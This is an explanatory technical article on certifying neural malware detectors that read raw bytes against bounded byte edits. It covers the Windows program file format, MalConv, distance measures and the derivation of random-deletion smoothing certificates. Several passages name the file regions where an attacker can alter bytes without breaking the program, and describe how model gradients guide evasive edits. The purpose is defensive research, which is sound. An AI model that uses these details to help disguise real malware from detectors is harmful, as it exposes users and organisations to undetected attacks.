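# Certified robustness of malware detectors against byte-level edits: how the certificates are made and what a byte radius guarantees

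## Malware detectors that read raw bytes, and what a robustness certificate says

Malware is software designed to do harm, such as stealing data or encrypting a disk for ransom. A malware detector decides whether a program file is malicious or benign, ideally before anyone runs it. Some detectors use a neural network that reads the raw bytes of the file, so nobody has to choose in advance which properties of the file matter. These networks catch most malware, but as with other machine-learned classifiers, small changes to their input can make them misclassify it. An attacker can often change a small part of a malicious file, keep its behaviour intact and get a benign verdict. A robustness certificate is a proof that, for a particular file and detector, no change within a stated budget alters the verdict. The budget might be 137 bytes inserted, deleted or replaced anywhere in the file. How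 much protection this gives depends first on what the bytes of a program do.

### A Windows program as a string of bytes

Most of this research concerns Windows programs, which use the Portable Executable (PE) format. A PE file is a sequence of bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and can be a few hundred to many millions of bytes long. Different parts of the sequence serve different purposes, which the format defines.

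The file opens with a DOS header, a leftover from the operating system that preceded Windows. According to *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020), a modern system needs only 6 of the header's 64 bytes: the letters MZ at the start and a four-byte number that gives the position of the PE header. Next comes the DOS stub, a tiny program that prints a message saying the file cannot run in DOS mode. The PE header then records the processor type, the number of sections and the time the file was built. An "optional" header, which every program must have, holds the information Windows needs to load the file into memory, and a section table gives the name, position and permissions of each section. The sections themselves hold the machine code, usually in one named .text, and other content such as data, constants and icons.

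There are gaps between sections because each section has to start at a multiple of a fixed number, the file alignment, which is 512 bytes by default (Pietrek, 1994, *Peering Inside the PE*). A section with 1,300 bytes of content therefore takes up 1,536 bytes on disk, and the last 236 are filler, normally zeros. A file can also contain bytes after its last section. Windows does not load them as part of the program, but some programs, such as installers, read them from disk for their own use.

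Much of the file can change without affecting what the program does. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, list the usual places for such changes: the old DOS header (which can also be lengthened), newly added sections, the unused space between sections, and the end of the file. Some header fields, such as the program's own version number, are only informational. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, note that the contents can be arranged in almost any order as long as the pointers in the headers are correct, and that functions within the code can also be reordered. Changing the code itself is riskier because one wrong byte can crash the program, though many instructions can be replaced with equivalents.

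An attacker can change at most a few hundred bytes in an alignment gap without affecting how the program runs, but can add any number of bytes to the end of the file. Some changes overwrite existing bytes, while others insert new ones and shift everything after them, so a certificate has to be defined for specific kinds of change.

### Reading a file without running it

Dynamic analysis runs a suspicious program in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records which files the program touches, which servers it contacts and so on. Static analysis reads the file without running it. Commercial products combine the two. Vendors keep the details secret, but Ponte and colleagues infer a common order from public information. Products first check for signatures, which are byte patterns from known malware, and this takes hundredths of a second per file. Static machine-learning models run next and take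 fractions of a second. Dynamic analysis takes several seconds, so it runs last, on the files that the earlier layers could not classify.

Behaviour is more direct evidence, but it is harder to get. Some malware detects the sandbox and hides its harmful behaviour, and a short run may never reach the harmful part. The proofs behind certificates also rely on verdicts about incomplete versions of a file, and an incomplete program generally cannot run, as Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) point out in *RS-Del*. Byte-level certificates of this kind are therefore limited to static detectors.

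Many static detectors use features that experts designed, such as the list of imported libraries or statistics about text strings. MalConv, a neural network that Raff and colleagues introduced, takes the raw bytes as input instead. It is small by current standards, and nearly every certified detector for bytes uses it or a close variant.

1. **Fixing the length.** MalConv takes in at most about 2 MB, which is 2,097,152 bytes in the version of Huang and colleagues. It ignores whatever lies beyond that point and pads shorter files. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes a special padding symbol, which makes 257 possible symbols in all, while *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) describes padding with zeros.
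2. **Embedding.** A table holds one row of 8 learned numbers for each possible symbol. The network looks up each byte and replaces it with its row.
3. **Convolution.** The network cuts the sequence into windows of 500 bytes with a stride of 500, so the windows do not overlap. A full-length input has 4,194 complete windows, each of them now a block of 500 × 8 = 4,000 numbers.
4. **Gating.** For each window, each of 128 filters computes two weighted sums of those 4,000 numbers. It sets the first to zero if it is negative, squeezes the second into the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the two. The second sum works as a gate that lets the first through or shuts it out.
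5. **Max pooling.** For each filter the network keeps only the largest value over all windows and forgets where it occurred. That leaves 128 numbers, however long the file.
6. **Verdict.** A final layer turns the 128 numbers into a probability that the file is malicious. The standard threshold is 0.5.

The embedding uses a lookup table to treat byte values as labels, and the network learns which of them behave alike. Feeding in the values as plain numbers would make 116 and 117 nearly the same input, although they mean different things in a program. In Intel machine code, 116 means "jump if equal" and 117 means "jump if not equal". In text, they are the letters t and u.

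An attacker who holds the model's weights can still use derivatives to choose byte edits, even though the network treats bytes as labels that cannot be changed by small amounts. Everything after the lookup has usable derivatives, so the attacker can compute how the score would respond to a shift in the 8 numbers at any position. Those derivatives indicate which of the 256 table rows would favour a benign verdict there. Max pooling makes the network more vulnerable because at most 128 windows, or 64,000 bytes, supply the values that reach the final layer, and a new window anywhere in the file can displace them.

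MalConv is no longer the best detector available. In *Bytes to Threats*, Eljamal and Hendawi (2026) trained a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, on the first 50,000 bytes of each file. It reached 98.35% accuracy, with false alarms on 1.94% of benign files. A MalConv baseline on the same data reached 95.71% accuracy, with false alarms on 3.56% of benign files.

### Evasion and the cost of a false alarm

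To evade a detector, an attacker takes a malicious file that the detector flags and alters it so that it still works as before but is classified as benign. Demetrio and colleagues evaded most of the classifiers they tested by changing roughly 2% of the input bytes. Malware that evades detection, by whatever means, is also common outside the laboratory. For the benchmark *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) gathered 6,315 malicious files that none of about 70 antivirus products flagged at first, but that several flagged when the files were scanned again at least 30 days later. The products may have missed these files for many reasons, including novelty, so the number does not measure deliberate byte edits.

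Making the detector more suspicious is not a practical remedy, because it would produce too many false positives, which are benign files that the detector calls malicious. Ponte and colleagues note that false positives can cause financial and reputational damage. Huang and colleagues say the usual target is a false positive rate below 0.1 to 1%, and they tune their own models to 0.5%.

Even a 1% false positive rate is high when most files are harmless. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that the detector released with EMBER2024 finds 94.48% of malware at that rate. If it scans 100,000 files and 100 of them are malicious, it finds about 94 of the malicious files and raises 999 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms are wrong.

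The false positive rate is also hard to keep low. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DRSM*, found that a MalConv with 98.91% accuracy on test files from 2020 flagged as malware 12.22% of the benign files they collected in 2022. The false positive rate of Eljamal and Hendawi's transformer rose to 14.24% on files whose bytes look almost random, as they do after compression or encryption.

A certified result is meaningful only alongside the false positive rate at which it was obtained. A detector that calls every file malicious never changes its verdict, so it is certifiably robust to any edit, but nobody would use it. If a defence makes a detector less able to tell malware from benign files, and the false positive rate is held fixed, the detector will miss more malware.

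### What a certificate states

Write f for the detector, x for a file and N(x) for a neighbourhood of x, meaning some set of files that counts as close to it. Huang and colleagues define a robustness certificate as a guarantee that

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x).

The neighbourhood is usually a ball, meaning all files within distance r of x. The distance is either the number of byte positions that differ (Hamming distance) or the fewest single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into the other (edit distance). The certified radius of x is the largest r for which the guarantee holds.

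The definition requires the verdict to stay the same but not to be correct, so a malicious file that the detector classifies as benign can also have a large certified radius. The guarantee also covers every x′ in the ball, whether or not it still works, and most of these files are broken programs that no attacker would want. Huang and colleagues argue that including them does no harm, since a proof about a larger set also holds for the working files inside it, and nobody has a manageable description of the set of working files alone. However, the proof may be more pessimistic than the real threat warrants.

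With 128 edits, an attacker can produce more than 255^128 different files, or about 10^308. That is too many to check one by one, so a certificate has to come from an argument about how the detector is built.

The older way to support a robustness claim is to run known attacks and report how many fail. This gives useful evidence, but only about the attacks and settings tested, and it has a poor record in machine learning. Huang and colleagues recall that other researchers defeated the defences in six of nine papers accepted at a major 2018 conference months before it took place, and thirteen more defences soon after. A certificate covers every attack that stays within its stated limit on edits, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but guarantees nothing beyond that limit. A detector with a valid certificate for 128 bytes can still be fooled by an attack that appends 10,000.

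### A vote over reduced copies

MalConv on its own is hard to certify because a single altered window could in principle supply all 128 maxima, and then nothing limits how far the score moves. The usual solution is smoothing, which leaves the network unchanged but changes how it is used to classify a file.

The original model becomes the base classifier. It never judges the whole file, only reduced copies of it, which may be what remains after random deletion of most bytes, or separate chunks of the file. The smoothed classifier is the vote over these copies. In symbols, if f_b is the base classifier and z is a reduced copy of x drawn at random, then

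p_y(x) = Pr[f_b(z) = y],

and the smoothed classifier returns the class y with the largest p_y(x). When the number of copies is small, as with chunks, the detector can count all the votes. When it is astronomically large, as with random deletion, the detector estimates the shares from a few thousand samples, and the certificate then holds with a stated probability, such as 95%.

Suppose 100 copies vote, 80 for malicious and 20 for benign, and the way they are made guarantees that a given budget of edits affects at most 25 of them. If all 25 had voted malicious and switched, the result would be 55 to 45 and the verdict would stand. If the edits could affect 30 copies, the vote could tie and the certificate would fail. Each switched vote narrows the margin by two, because one side loses it and the other gains it.

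The proof requires only the vote and a bound on how many copies an edit can reach, so a newer network could replace MalConv without changing the proof. The quality of the base classifier still matters, because a lopsided vote tolerates more edits than a narrow one. Classifying fragments is hard, since much of a malicious program is ordinary code. When Raff and colleagues trained networks on pieces of 500 to 10,000 bytes, accuracy on new files often fell to between 65 and 80%. Certified detectors therefore use a base classifier trained on reduced copies from the start, and the main design decision is how much to remove.

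Some detectors that do not read bytes also use smoothing. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) classify a file by majority vote over 50 altered copies of its feature list. The field is young, and the three earlier certified malware detectors in their comparison table all date from 2023 or later. The table omits the one by Huang and colleagues.

### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

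Two numbers summarise a certified detector's performance on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered files that the detector classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Here is an invented test set of ten files.

| File | True class | Verdict | Certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | malicious | malicious | 210 |
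| 2 | malicious | malicious | 150 |
| 3 | malicious | malicious | 90 |
| 4 | malicious | malicious | 40 |
| 5 | malicious | benign | 160 |
| 6 | benign | benign | 180 |
| 7 | benign | benign | 130 |
| 8 | benign | benign | 75 |
| 9 | benign | benign | 20 |
| 10 | benign | malicious | 10 |

The detector is wrong about files 5 and 10, so clean accuracy is 80%. At a radius of 50 bytes, files 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 and 8 are both correctly classified and certified, so certified accuracy is 60%. At 128 bytes, only files 1, 2, 6 and 7 remain, and it falls to 40%. File 5 has a radius of 160 bytes but never counts, because its certificate guarantees a wrong label. An attacker normally cares only about the malicious files, and the detector certifies two of those five at 128 bytes. That is also 40%, but the rate for malicious files can differ from the rate for all files.

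Clean and certified accuracy can differ widely. One detector of Saha and colleagues, which votes over four chunks, has a clean accuracy of 98.18% and a certified accuracy of 12.2%. The deletion-based detector of Huang and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 96.5% and a certified accuracy of 91% at 128 bytes. These figures don't establish which detector is more robust, because the two certificates cover different attacks. The deletion-based detector's certificate covers 128 single-byte edits anywhere in the file, whereas the four-chunk detector's covers the rewriting of one contiguous block, possibly hundreds of thousands of bytes long, that touches no more than two chunks.

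## Choosing how to count changes to a program

A budget of 128 bytes means little without a rule for counting changes. Inserting one byte can count as one change under one distance measure and almost a hundred thousand under another. The choice of measure determines which attackers a certificate covers, so it comes before the choice of detector or proof.

### Comparing files position by position

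Most early work on certified robustness dealt with images, where researchers usually measure changes with the l_p distances. These compare two inputs of the same length, position by position. For files, x_i is the byte at position i of the original file, and x′_i is the byte at the same position of the altered file.

- The l_0 distance, or Hamming distance, is the number of positions where x_i ≠ x′_i.
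- The l_2 distance is √(Σ (x_i − x′_i)²), the ordinary straight-line distance.
- The l_∞ distance is the largest value of |x_i − x′_i| at any position.

PE files commonly begin with the bytes 77, 90, 144 and 0. If someone changes the 144 to 147 and the 0 to 4, the l_0 distance is 2, the l_2 distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the l_∞ distance is 4.

The l_2 and l_∞ distances treat byte values as amounts, which suits pixels but not programs. Changing a byte from 116 to 117 counts as 1 under both distances, even where it reverses the condition of a jump. Overwriting an unused zero in an alignment gap with 255 counts as 255, even though it has no effect on how the program runs.

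The usual l_2 certificates for images also rely on adding real-valued noise, which doesn't work for bytes because each byte is one of 256 symbols. Huang and colleagues give the example of a file containing the hexadecimal (base 16) bytes 78, 74, 2D and 00. An l_2 ball around this file would include the result of adding −0.09, 0.07, 0.01 and 0.1 to those bytes, but no file can contain such values.

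A designer could add the noise after the network's lookup table has turned each byte into a row of real numbers. If no two rows of the table are more than D apart, substituting k bytes moves the embedded file by at most D√k, so an l_2 radius of R again gives a Hamming certificate, one that covers (R/D)² substitutions.

Some researchers have used l_2 on bytes anyway, for attacks. *Generation & Evaluation of Adversarial Examples for Malware Obfuscation* (2019) reports that altered malware built with the l_2 distance fooled classifiers more often than malware built with l_0. It rejects l_∞ because limiting the largest change to any byte does not limit the number of inserted bytes. But a distance that helps an attack's search may not suit a certificate, which needs one that describes what the attacker can do.

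All l_p distances are also undefined for files of different lengths, so an l_p ball around a file contains only files of the same length. Padding partly avoids this problem. If a detector pads every file to 2 MB, appending 500 bytes to a short file overwrites 500 padding symbols, so the Hamming distance between the padded inputs is 500. Padding does not help when an attacker inserts bytes earlier in the file.

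### Edit distance and the choice of operations

Edit distance handles insertions directly. Huang and colleagues define it over a set O of allowed operations, which can include deleting a byte (del), inserting one (ins) and substituting one for another (sub). The distance dist_O(x, x′) is the smallest number of operations from O that turns x into x′.

The choice of O is part of the claim. Allowing all three operations gives the Levenshtein distance, which is what "edit distance" means here unless a narrower set is named. Allowing only substitutions gives the Hamming distance, under which files of different lengths are infinitely far apart. If only insertions and deletions are allowed, replacing a byte counts as two edits, a deletion and an insertion.

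Different attacks require different sets of edit operations. Overwriting the filler between sections takes only substitutions. Appending data takes insertions, and usually a few substitutions if the headers have to describe the new data. A smaller set gives the attacker fewer options, so it may permit a larger certified radius, but the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who uses an operation outside the set.

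If O contains deletion without insertion, or the reverse, the distance also depends on direction, as *AdaptDel* (2025) points out. For example, if an attacker may only insert bytes, a file with 50 added bytes is at distance 50 from the original, but no number of insertions can turn it back into the original. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the insertion-only and deletion-only balls as inverses of each other, meaning that x′ is in the insertion ball around x exactly when x is in the deletion ball around x′.

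The direction of an edit matters when a scanner certifies the file it has received, which may already be the altered one. To establish that inserting up to 50 bytes did not change the verdict, the scanner needs a certificate that covers deleting up to 50 bytes from the received file. A certificate for the full Levenshtein distance avoids this problem because that distance is the same in both directions.

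For two files of equal length, the Levenshtein distance is never larger than the Hamming distance, because substituting every differing byte turns one file into the other. A Levenshtein certificate of radius 128 therefore covers every file that a Hamming certificate of radius 128 covers, and many more.

### One byte at the front of a file

Take a file of 100,000 bytes and insert one byte at the front. The edit distance is 1.

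To compare the files position by position, drop the last byte of the new file so that the lengths match. Every position now holds the byte that used to be one place earlier. If the bytes are independent and uniformly random, two neighbouring bytes are equal with probability 1/256, so the expected number of differing positions is

100,000 × 255/256 ≈ 99,609,

or about 99.6% of the file. For the l_2 distance, the expected squared difference between two such bytes is (256² − 1)/6 ≈ 10,922.5. Over 100,000 positions the distance is about

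√(100,000 × 10,922.5) ≈ 33,000.

The l_∞ distance is almost certain to be 254 or 255, and 255 is the largest value it can take.

Real programs are less random than this. A run of 236 zeros that shifts by one place still has zeros in 235 of its old positions. If 30,000 of the 100,000 bytes lay in long runs of zeros and the rest looked random, about 69,700 positions would differ and the l_2 distance would be about 27,700. Both numbers are still far larger than the edit distance of 1.

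A Windows program must begin with MZ to run, but attackers can insert bytes after those two letters by lengthening the old DOS header and correcting the fields that record where everything else is. The edit distance is the number of inserted bytes plus the number of corrected ones, while the Hamming distance includes most of the file. A Hamming certificate with a radius of a few hundred bytes gives no protection against this change.

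### What changes that preserve behaviour cost in bytes

The counts below include only the direct change to the code. When code moves, correcting references to it from other parts of the program adds to these counts.

| Change | Edit distance | Hamming distance |
|---|---|---|
| An equivalent of the same length replaces one short instruction | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |
| Three bytes of code replace ten, and all later bytes move up | 7 to 10 | Most later bytes |
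| Two registers swap roles throughout the program | About 1 per affected instruction | About the same |
| A 10,000-byte function moves 200,000 bytes further on | Up to 20,000 | About 209,000 |
| A developer recompiles the program with other settings | Up to the length of the longer file | Most of the code |

The smallest changes are possible because Intel's machine code often has two ways to write the same instruction. For example, the bytes 31 C0 and 33 C0 (in hexadecimal) both set the register eax, one of the processor's small internal storage slots, to zero. Changing one byte turns one version into the other.

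Compilers can replace a pair of instructions that takes 10 bytes with a faster equivalent that takes as few as 3, as Ren, Ho and colleagues (2021) show in *Unleashing the Hidden Power of Compiler Optimization on Binary Code Difference*. For the 3-byte version, the edit distance is at least 7, because the lengths differ by 7, and at most 10. If seven do-nothing bytes fill the gap, later code stays where it is and the Hamming distance is also at most 10.

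If the gap closes, every reference across it may need correcting. The documentation for Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser, gives an example in which the bytes E9 3D 00 00 00 are at address 00401000. E9 means "jump", and the other four bytes give the distance from the end of the instruction to its target. The instruction ends at 00401005, and 3D is 61 in decimal, so the target is 00401042. If the code in between shrinks by seven bytes, the distance falls to 54, which is 36 in hexadecimal. Changing 3D to 36 is one more edit, even though nobody changed what the program does at that place.

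Large programs contain many such references. Chromium's *Software Updates* says that chrome.dll, the browser's main file, contains roughly half a million internal pointers, and that a few changes to the source code alter almost all of them. Percival, in *Naïve Differences of Executable Code*, observes that a changed address usually differs only in its last one or two bytes. Adding a few lines to a program of this size may therefore produce between half a million and a million byte edits.

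Much of the difference between two versions of Chrome can come from addresses. For one update, a general-purpose comparison tool produced a file of 704,512 bytes. Chromium's tool, which replaces addresses with symbolic labels before comparing the versions, produced one of 78,848 bytes, about a ninth of the size.

Reassigning registers leaves instructions in place but changes them throughout the program. If two registers swap roles and 25,000 instructions each use one of them, encoded in a single byte, the swap counts as about 25,000 edits by either measure.

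Moving the function takes many edits because edit distance has no "move" operation, so the attacker has to delete 10,000 bytes in one place and insert them in another. The 200,000 bytes that the function moves past also shift, which makes the Hamming distance very large if those bytes look random. The edit distance depends on the shorter of the two blocks that change places, so moving the same function past a neighbour of 300 bytes takes at most 600 edits. If the function moves to the end of the file and other bytes fill its old place, both distances are at most about 20,000, counting the added length as overwritten padding.

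The number of bytes that change when a program is recompiled varies, but Percival's measurements indicate the scale. He compared versions of a program of about 450,000 bytes, built for Digital's Alpha processors, using a tool that stores a patch made of copied stretches and new bytes. Moving from one standard optimisation level to the next required a patch of 78,390 bytes, changing how the compiler allocated registers required 97,923, and adding a single print statement required 50,613. A patch size is not an edit distance, since it depends on how the tool encodes and compresses the changes, but these sizes are far above an edit limit of a few hundred bytes.

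### Bytes and behaviour

Two programs that do the same thing can thus differ by many bytes. *AsmRAG* (2026) defines "the same thing" using trace equivalence, which requires every trace of the original program to have a matching trace in the variant. A trace is the sequence of observable events in one run of a program, such as writes to memory and requests to the operating system. This definition puts no limit on how many bytes may change.

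Ren and colleagues searched for compiler settings that make a program's code as different as possible from its unoptimised version, and checked that the results still passed the programs' tests. They scored the differences with BinHunt, a tool that compares the structure and meaning of code on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. With the GCC compiler, the tuned programs averaged 0.77 against their own unoptimised versions, close to the 0.79 between two unrelated software packages, Coreutils and OpenSSL. Although BinHunt is designed to look past surface differences, it could barely distinguish the same program compiled with other settings from a different program.

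Malware authors already vary their compiler settings. Ren and colleagues collected variants of Mirai, which infects internet-connected devices, for a year, ending in December 2019. Up to 42% of the variants were compiled with non-default settings, and antivirus products detected these less often than the rest.

Conversely, a tiny change in bytes can greatly change a program's behaviour. *Instance Attack* (2022) gives the example of changing the byte 53 to 52, which turns "push ebx" into "push edx". The instruction now saves the wrong register, and the function stops working. The same substitution could be harmless as part of a consistent renaming of registers, so its effect depends on the rest of the program.

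Programs are less brittle than this example suggests. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, randomly deleted, copied or swapped whole statements or instructions in 22 programs. On average, 36.8% of these mutations left the programs' test results unchanged, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%. Such mutations are more orderly than random byte edits, and passing the tests does not prove that behaviour is identical. Still, most of the mutations changed the test results, even though each was a single small edit.

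A better distance would put every program closer to others with the same label than to any with a different label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call such a distance aligned and prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Under an aligned distance, a new malicious file must be closer to a known malicious file than to a known benign one, and a new benign file must be closer to the benign one. Comparing these two distances would therefore classify every program correctly without the detector.

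If the distance is imperfect, a certified radius can be too large as well as too small. Suppose an ordinary updater and a malicious downloader share all their code and differ only in 20 bytes of the web address from which they fetch a program. A detector with a certified radius of 20 or more on either file must give both the same verdict, so it misclassifies one of them.

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this problem on images of handwritten digits. They took a model with a certified accuracy of 87% at a particular l_∞ radius and altered images within that radius until people read them as other digits. The model's labels matched the human readers' on 60% of the images altered automatically and on only 12% of those altered by hand. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on malware, and it would be harder because people cannot judge an altered program at a glance. The same problem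 may occur there, which is a reason not to assume that a larger radius is always better.

### The case for a byte budget

Huang and colleagues justify edit distance by the effort an attack requires. Many evasion methods work in rounds, each time making a small local edit that keeps the program working and then checking the detector's response. For these methods, the edit distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so an attacker who wants to save time has a reason to keep it small. Any change to a file, whatever its effect on the program, can also be written as insertions, deletions and substitutions of bytes, so the measure applies to every attack.

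They also compare their budget with YARA, a widely used tool that detects malware with hand-written rules. When they ran a commercial set of rules on a sample of files, 83% of the matches involved fewer than 128 bytes. Their detector can therefore certify some files against as many edits as it would take to defeat most of those rules.

Attackers may have another reason to limit their changes. *On the Robustness of Malware Detectors to Adversarial Samples* (2024) repeats the argument that heavy alteration can leave recognisable patterns, which become new signatures for defenders. The study therefore includes small changes among the attacker's goals and measures them with a length-normalised Levenshtein distance. Whether this reason applies depends on the defender's other tools, because a byte-level classifier alone does not penalise large changes.

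Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, reject limits on the size of changes to malware. Changes to an image need to be small because a person may look at the image and notice a large one. Nobody looks at a program's bytes this way, and a malicious file that has grown by a megabyte does just as much harm if it still runs.

The difficulty of a change has little to do with its size. Off-the-shelf tools can add a million bytes of new sections to a program with one command, whereas removing an entry from its list of imported functions may require the source code, even though it may involve only a few dozen bytes.

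Huang and colleagues concede part of this. Some methods make millions of edits, and in their tests the median distance ranged from 17 bytes to 2.1 million bytes across methods. They regard a byte budget as a step towards a realistic model of attackers. Their argument about attacker effort holds when each round of an attack changes a few bytes, but not when a single round can add an entire section. A byte radius is therefore best read as protection against small, scattered edits. It doesn't show whether a detector can withstand attackers who add material in bulk.

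### Counting instructions, blocks or behaviour instead

Edit distance can instead be measured in units larger than bytes. Huang and colleagues use a disassembler, which translates machine code back into readable instructions, to split the file into instructions. The bytes 83 EC 5C form the single instruction "sub esp, 5Ch", so replacing it counts as 1 edit instead of up to 3. If the moved function of 10,000 bytes contained 2,500 instructions, moving it would take at most 5,000 edits instead of 20,000. Swapping registers would take as many edits as before, because it changes about one byte in each instruction.

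Counting instructions also excludes edits that leave only part of an instruction. But the count depends on the disassembler. Intel instructions vary in length, so changing one byte can move the instruction boundaries the disassembler finds after it, and a single byte edit may count as several instruction edits. An instruction radius of 100 therefore does not necessarily cover 100 byte edits.

Other distances include a move operation. *Pairwise sequence alignment with block and character edit operations* (Alıcıoğlu and Alkan, 2023) studies a block edit distance for genetic sequences, in which moving or deleting a whole block counts the same as editing one character. The moved function would count as 1, plus the corrected references. Calculating such distances is slow. The running time of the paper's algorithm on sequences of lengths m and n grows with m²·n times the range of permitted block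 sizes, and m²·n alone is 10^15 for two files of 100,000 bytes.

*Online Pattern Matching for String Edit Distance with Moves* (2014) gives a faster approximation, but its error factor can grow with the square of the logarithm of the length. These algorithms also compare only two given files, whereas a certificate needs a bound on how much a detector's vote can change across every file in the ball, including files in which an arbitrarily long block has moved.

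Distances based on behaviour come closest to measuring what matters to the attacker. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (2024) records the requests that two programs make to Windows while they run and computes the edit distance between the two sequences, adjusted for length. Because malware may act randomly, the comparison allows for some variation between runs. By this test, over 91% of the files altered by the paper's own method kept their behaviour, compared with fewer than half for one earlier method. The measure is useful for checking a finished attack, but it requires running both programs, which nobody can do for every file in a ball. Ren and colleagues note that a purely semantic comparison of programs is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, so analysing the code instead does not remove the difficulty.

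The remaining option is to list the transformations the attacker may use. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) says such a description should cover which transformations are available, whether they preserve behaviour, whether the result looks plausible, and whether it survives the defender's preprocessing. *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (2020) defines attackers on source code as sequences of behaviour-preserving transformations and trains models to resist them. The training improves robustness in experiments but yields no certificate. Huang and colleagues mention one method that certifies text classifiers against rules for transforming strings, but it works only for small sets of rules and one type of neural network.

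Gimenez and colleagues move furthest from measuring distance. Given a set M of transformations, they write P ≤_M P′ if those transformations can turn program P into P′. A detector is robust if, whenever it calls P malicious and P ≤_M P′, it also calls P′ malicious. The ordering has no radius, so the attacker may apply the transformations any number of times. The definition is also one-sided, because it allows the detector to call a benign program malicious after it is transformed.

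A detector can meet the definition by using only features that the transformations can never decrease, and a score that never falls when a feature rises. For example, if an attacker can add sections but not remove them, the number of sections qualifies, but the share of a particular byte value does not, because adding other bytes lowers it. A transformation missing from the list M can break the guarantee, whereas a byte-level certificate holds for any change within its radius.

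Edit distance also makes it easier to prove something about a vote. If two files are r edits apart, they have a common subsequence (a series of bytes that appears in both in the same order) that leaves out at most r bytes of either file. A random deletion that removes those bytes turns both files into the same reduced copy, so the base classifier must give both the same vote.

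## Certifying against scattered edits by deleting bytes at random

A certificate against scattered edits is calculated from how often random deletion removes every byte an attacker altered. The calculation is easiest to follow in an older method for images, which masks pixels instead of deleting them.

### Masking positions

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, ablate an image by keeping k randomly chosen pixels and replacing the rest with a special null value. The base classifier labels many copies ablated this way, and each label counts as a vote.

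Suppose an attacker overwrites r positions of an input that has n positions. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k positions out of n, and C(n − r, k) of them avoid all the altered positions. For those choices, the original and the altered input give identical copies. The attacker can therefore influence at most a share

Δ = 1 − C(n − r, k) / C(n, k)

of the votes. With n = 10, k = 2 and r = 1, for example, 36 of the 45 choices avoid the altered position, so Δ = 0.2. If μ is the share of all possible copies that vote for the verdict, the verdict stands as long as μ − Δ > 1/2.

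On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, keeping 45 pixels and masking the rest gave an accuracy of about 97% and a median certified radius of 8 pixels. Keeping only 5 pixels reduced the accuracy to about 32%. Another method, which added random noise instead of masking pixels, reached a median certified radius of 4 pixels.

Huang and colleagues adapted ablation to programs as a baseline for their own method. They added a "masked" symbol to the 256 byte values and made k proportional to the length of the file. The certificate covers only overwriting, because inserting a byte shifts the file's contents, and most of its masked copies then no longer match those of the original.

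### Deleting bytes and closing the gaps

RS-Del, the method of Huang and colleagues, avoids this problem by deleting each byte independently with probability p_del (p below) and keeping the rest in their original order. A particular set of deletions that keeps m of n bytes has probability p^(n − m) × (1 − p)^m. At p = 99.5%, a file of 250,000 bytes shrinks to about 1,250 bytes.

The shortened copy has no markers where bytes were deleted, so an inserted byte leaves no trace once the random deletion removes it. A method that only deletes bytes can therefore also certify against insertions and substitutions. Similar files only have to produce similar collections of copies, so the deletions do not have to resemble the attacker's edits.

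When Huang and colleagues trained MalConv on such shortened files, they kept at least 500 bytes, the width of one window, because training was otherwise unstable. They did not apply this minimum when classifying files.

To classify and certify a file, the detector then takes these steps:

1. It draws 1,000 shortened copies, runs the base classifier on each and takes the majority vote as the verdict.
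2. It draws 4,000 new copies and counts how many vote for that verdict. Reusing the first batch would bias the count towards whichever class happened to do well in it.
3. It turns the count into a lower bound on μ that holds with 95% confidence. If all n votes agree, the bound is 0.05^(1/n), which is 0.99925 for n = 4,000.
4. It abstains if the bound is below the share that the verdict needs, normally one half. Otherwise it puts the bound into a formula for the radius.

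### Deriving the radius

Certificates for images with added noise usually use the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, to find the worst base classifier consistent with the observed μ. This requires ranking all possible copies by how much more likely each is to come from the original input than from the altered one.

With deletion, this ranking is impractical to compute, because the same short copy can arise from a file in an enormous number of ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. The ranking would also differ for every altered file in the ball.

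Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing deletions instead of the copies they produce. Let x be the n-byte file to certify, x′ an altered version with n′ bytes, and L the length of their longest common subsequence.

Call the L bytes of this subsequence the marked bytes in each file. Any deletion of x that keeps only marked bytes matches a deletion of x′ that keeps the same marked bytes. Both produce the same copy, so they get the same vote. If they keep m bytes, their probabilities are p^(n − m) × (1 − p)^m for x and p^(n′ − m) × (1 − p)^m for x′. The second is p^(n′ − n) times the first, whatever the value of m.

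The other deletions of x keep at least one unmarked byte. A deletion removes all n − L unmarked bytes with probability p^(n − L), so these unpaired deletions have a total probability of 1 − p^(n − L). Even if every one of them votes for the verdict, the paired deletions must supply the rest of μ, which is at least μ − 1 + p^(n − L). Their partners carry those votes over to x′. The unpaired deletions of x′ may contribute nothing, but they cannot subtract votes. Hence

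share of votes at x′ ≥ p^(n′ − n) × (μ − 1 + p^(n − L)).

If the attacker substitutes r bytes, the length stays the same and L is at least n − r. The bound becomes

**μ − 1 + p^r.**

If the attacker mixes a insertions, b deletions and s substitutions, the bound becomes p^(a − b) × (μ − 1 + p^(b + s)). For a fixed total of r edits, it is lowest when all of them are substitutions, because a substitution both removes an original byte and adds a foreign one. The radius is therefore the same for Levenshtein distance, which counts all three kinds of edit, as for Hamming distance, which counts only substitutions.

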